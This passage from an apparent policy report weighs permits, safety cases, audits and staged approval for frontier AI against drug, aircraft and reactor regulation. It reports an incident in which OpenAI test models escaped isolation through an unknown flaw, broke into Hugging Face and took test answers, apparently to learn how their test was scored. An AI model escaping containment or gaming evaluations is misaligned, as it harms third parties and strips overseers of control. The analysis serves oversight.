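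*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that tests of one version of a model do not show how the next retrained version will behave, so a claim about future versions should be about the training recipe. By the 3/*n* rule, 20 retrained versions with no failures would rule out only failure rates above roughly 15%. A company can retrain a small medical program 20 times, but few could afford to do that with a frontier model. Neither the FDA's rules on change control plans nor the EU's AI Act explicitly requires an estimate of this failure rate.

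### Harm before release

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI (2026), it had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had isolated them from the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them and got out. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and took some from its database. METR investigated the following month and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It thought their main aim was probably to learn how the test was scored.

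A licence required only for release would not have covered all the models involved in the incident. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. The incident is also relevant to the problem of models detecting tests, because these models had enough information about their test to guess where its answers were.

Other industries need permission for dangerous experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that drug companies must give the FDA detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, while governments generally cannot see how AI companies use their models internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, describe two further examples:

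- **Experimental aircraft.** Before a test flight, the manufacturer tells the FAA the purpose of the flights, roughly how many it needs and where they will take place. The aircraft must keep to that area and away from densely populated places.
- **Test reactors.** The operator needs a construction permit and then an operating licence, even if it will never sell electricity. It must submit safety analyses and a physical security plan, report incidents and admit inspectors.

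A comparable permit for AI might require a developer to describe how it will contain a model, who will watch the test and how they will shut it down. Such a permit might not have prevented the July break-in, because an inspector could easily have missed a flaw nobody knew about. But an inspector might have insisted on closer monitoring, which OpenAI itself said it needed to strengthen.

Stix and colleagues left aircraft and reactors out of their main comparison because accidents with them usually do local damage. They thought dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides were closer comparisons because these can spread quickly and are hard to recover. A test pilot can fly over a desert, and a volunteer in a drug trial has agreed to take the risk, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk when the models reached it over the internet.

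A permit system would also have to exempt most research. AI companies run many small experiments, and a two-month wait for each would stop much useful work, including work on safety. Permits could reasonably be required only for testing the most capable models with their safeguards removed, or for using the most capable models on a company's important internal systems.

### Copied weights and foreign developers

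When a drug fails its trials, the company shelves it, and thieves have little reason to steal it. But a model that fails a safety test may be the one that criminals or foreign governments most want. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Running it at full speed takes expensive computers, but far fewer than training it did.

Copying also weakens a regulator's power to correct mistakes. The FAA can ground every aircraft of a type, and the FDA can withdraw a drug. Commerce could make Anthropic withdraw Fable because customers reached the model through Anthropic's service. If Anthropic had published the weights, or a thief had taken them, the order would not have affected the copies. The case for approval before release is therefore stronger for a model with published weights than for one the developer can switch off.

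Foreign developers create a similar gap. A company that wants to sell an unapproved foreign drug in the United States needs pharmacies, doctors and usually insurers to cooperate, whereas anyone can download an open foreign model. When Anthropic tested the Fable jailbreak, China's Kimi K2.7 could do the same task, so withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. If the best foreign models are some months behind, a licence for American models would only delay attackers, but it could still give defenders those months to repair their systems.

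Carpenter and Ezell expect common international rules to matter more for AI than for drugs, since developers could move to countries with weaker rules. But large training runs are hard to hide because they use so many chips and so much electricity. The history of drug regulation is also mildly encouraging, since Europe's looser rules did not lead the United States to lower its standards, though Europe took decades to catch up.

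### Safety cases, audits and staged approval

Advocates of AI oversight have three main replies to these difficulties. The first is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that its model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, and support this by showing either that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards block such requests, with test results for each step. Nuclear operators already submit something similar in their safety analyses.

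A safety case suits unfamiliar products because the regulator does not need a detailed rule for every feature. The need for such rules was a problem for new reactor designs. A safety case also makes the assumptions visible. Stix and colleagues recommend that any event that undermines a claim in the safety case count as an incident and trigger emergency plans. After the July break-in, for instance, a developer could no longer claim that its isolated test environment was secure.

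A developer writes its own safety case and may withhold contrary evidence, as Boeing's representatives did with the MCAS simulator test. The value of a safety case therefore depends on how well an outsider checks it and whether that person has access to unfavourable evidence.

Audits of the developer could supply that check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and safety decisions. This reduces the difficulty of deciding what counts as a new product, because the company remains the same when its models change. The FAA similarly audits aircraft factories as well as aircraft designs.

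Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit today could therefore find careless practices but might miss deliberate concealment.

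Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to expire automatically when its assumptions stop being true, and they would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after major changes. This would fit AI's release schedule much better than a single approval, though someone would still need the legal power to act on bad findings.

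Staged approval would provide such a power at several points. The two checks in *Certified Safe* come before training and before deployment. A fuller version could add a check before a company uses a model widely on its own systems, and a limited release before the public one. Each stage would produce evidence for the next, as the phases of a drug trial do. If trusted customers made a million closely monitored requests without a serious failure, the 3/*n* rule would exclude failure rates above three in a million for that kind of use.

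Trusted customers do not behave like attackers, however, so a limited release would show more about accidents than about misuse. A drug trial can start with a few dozen people because any harm will probably be limited to them. A model that might escape or help cause an epidemic could be as dangerous in the first stage as in the last, so the most demanding check might have to come before anyone runs it. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would need a separate approval, because a regulator could not reverse their publication.
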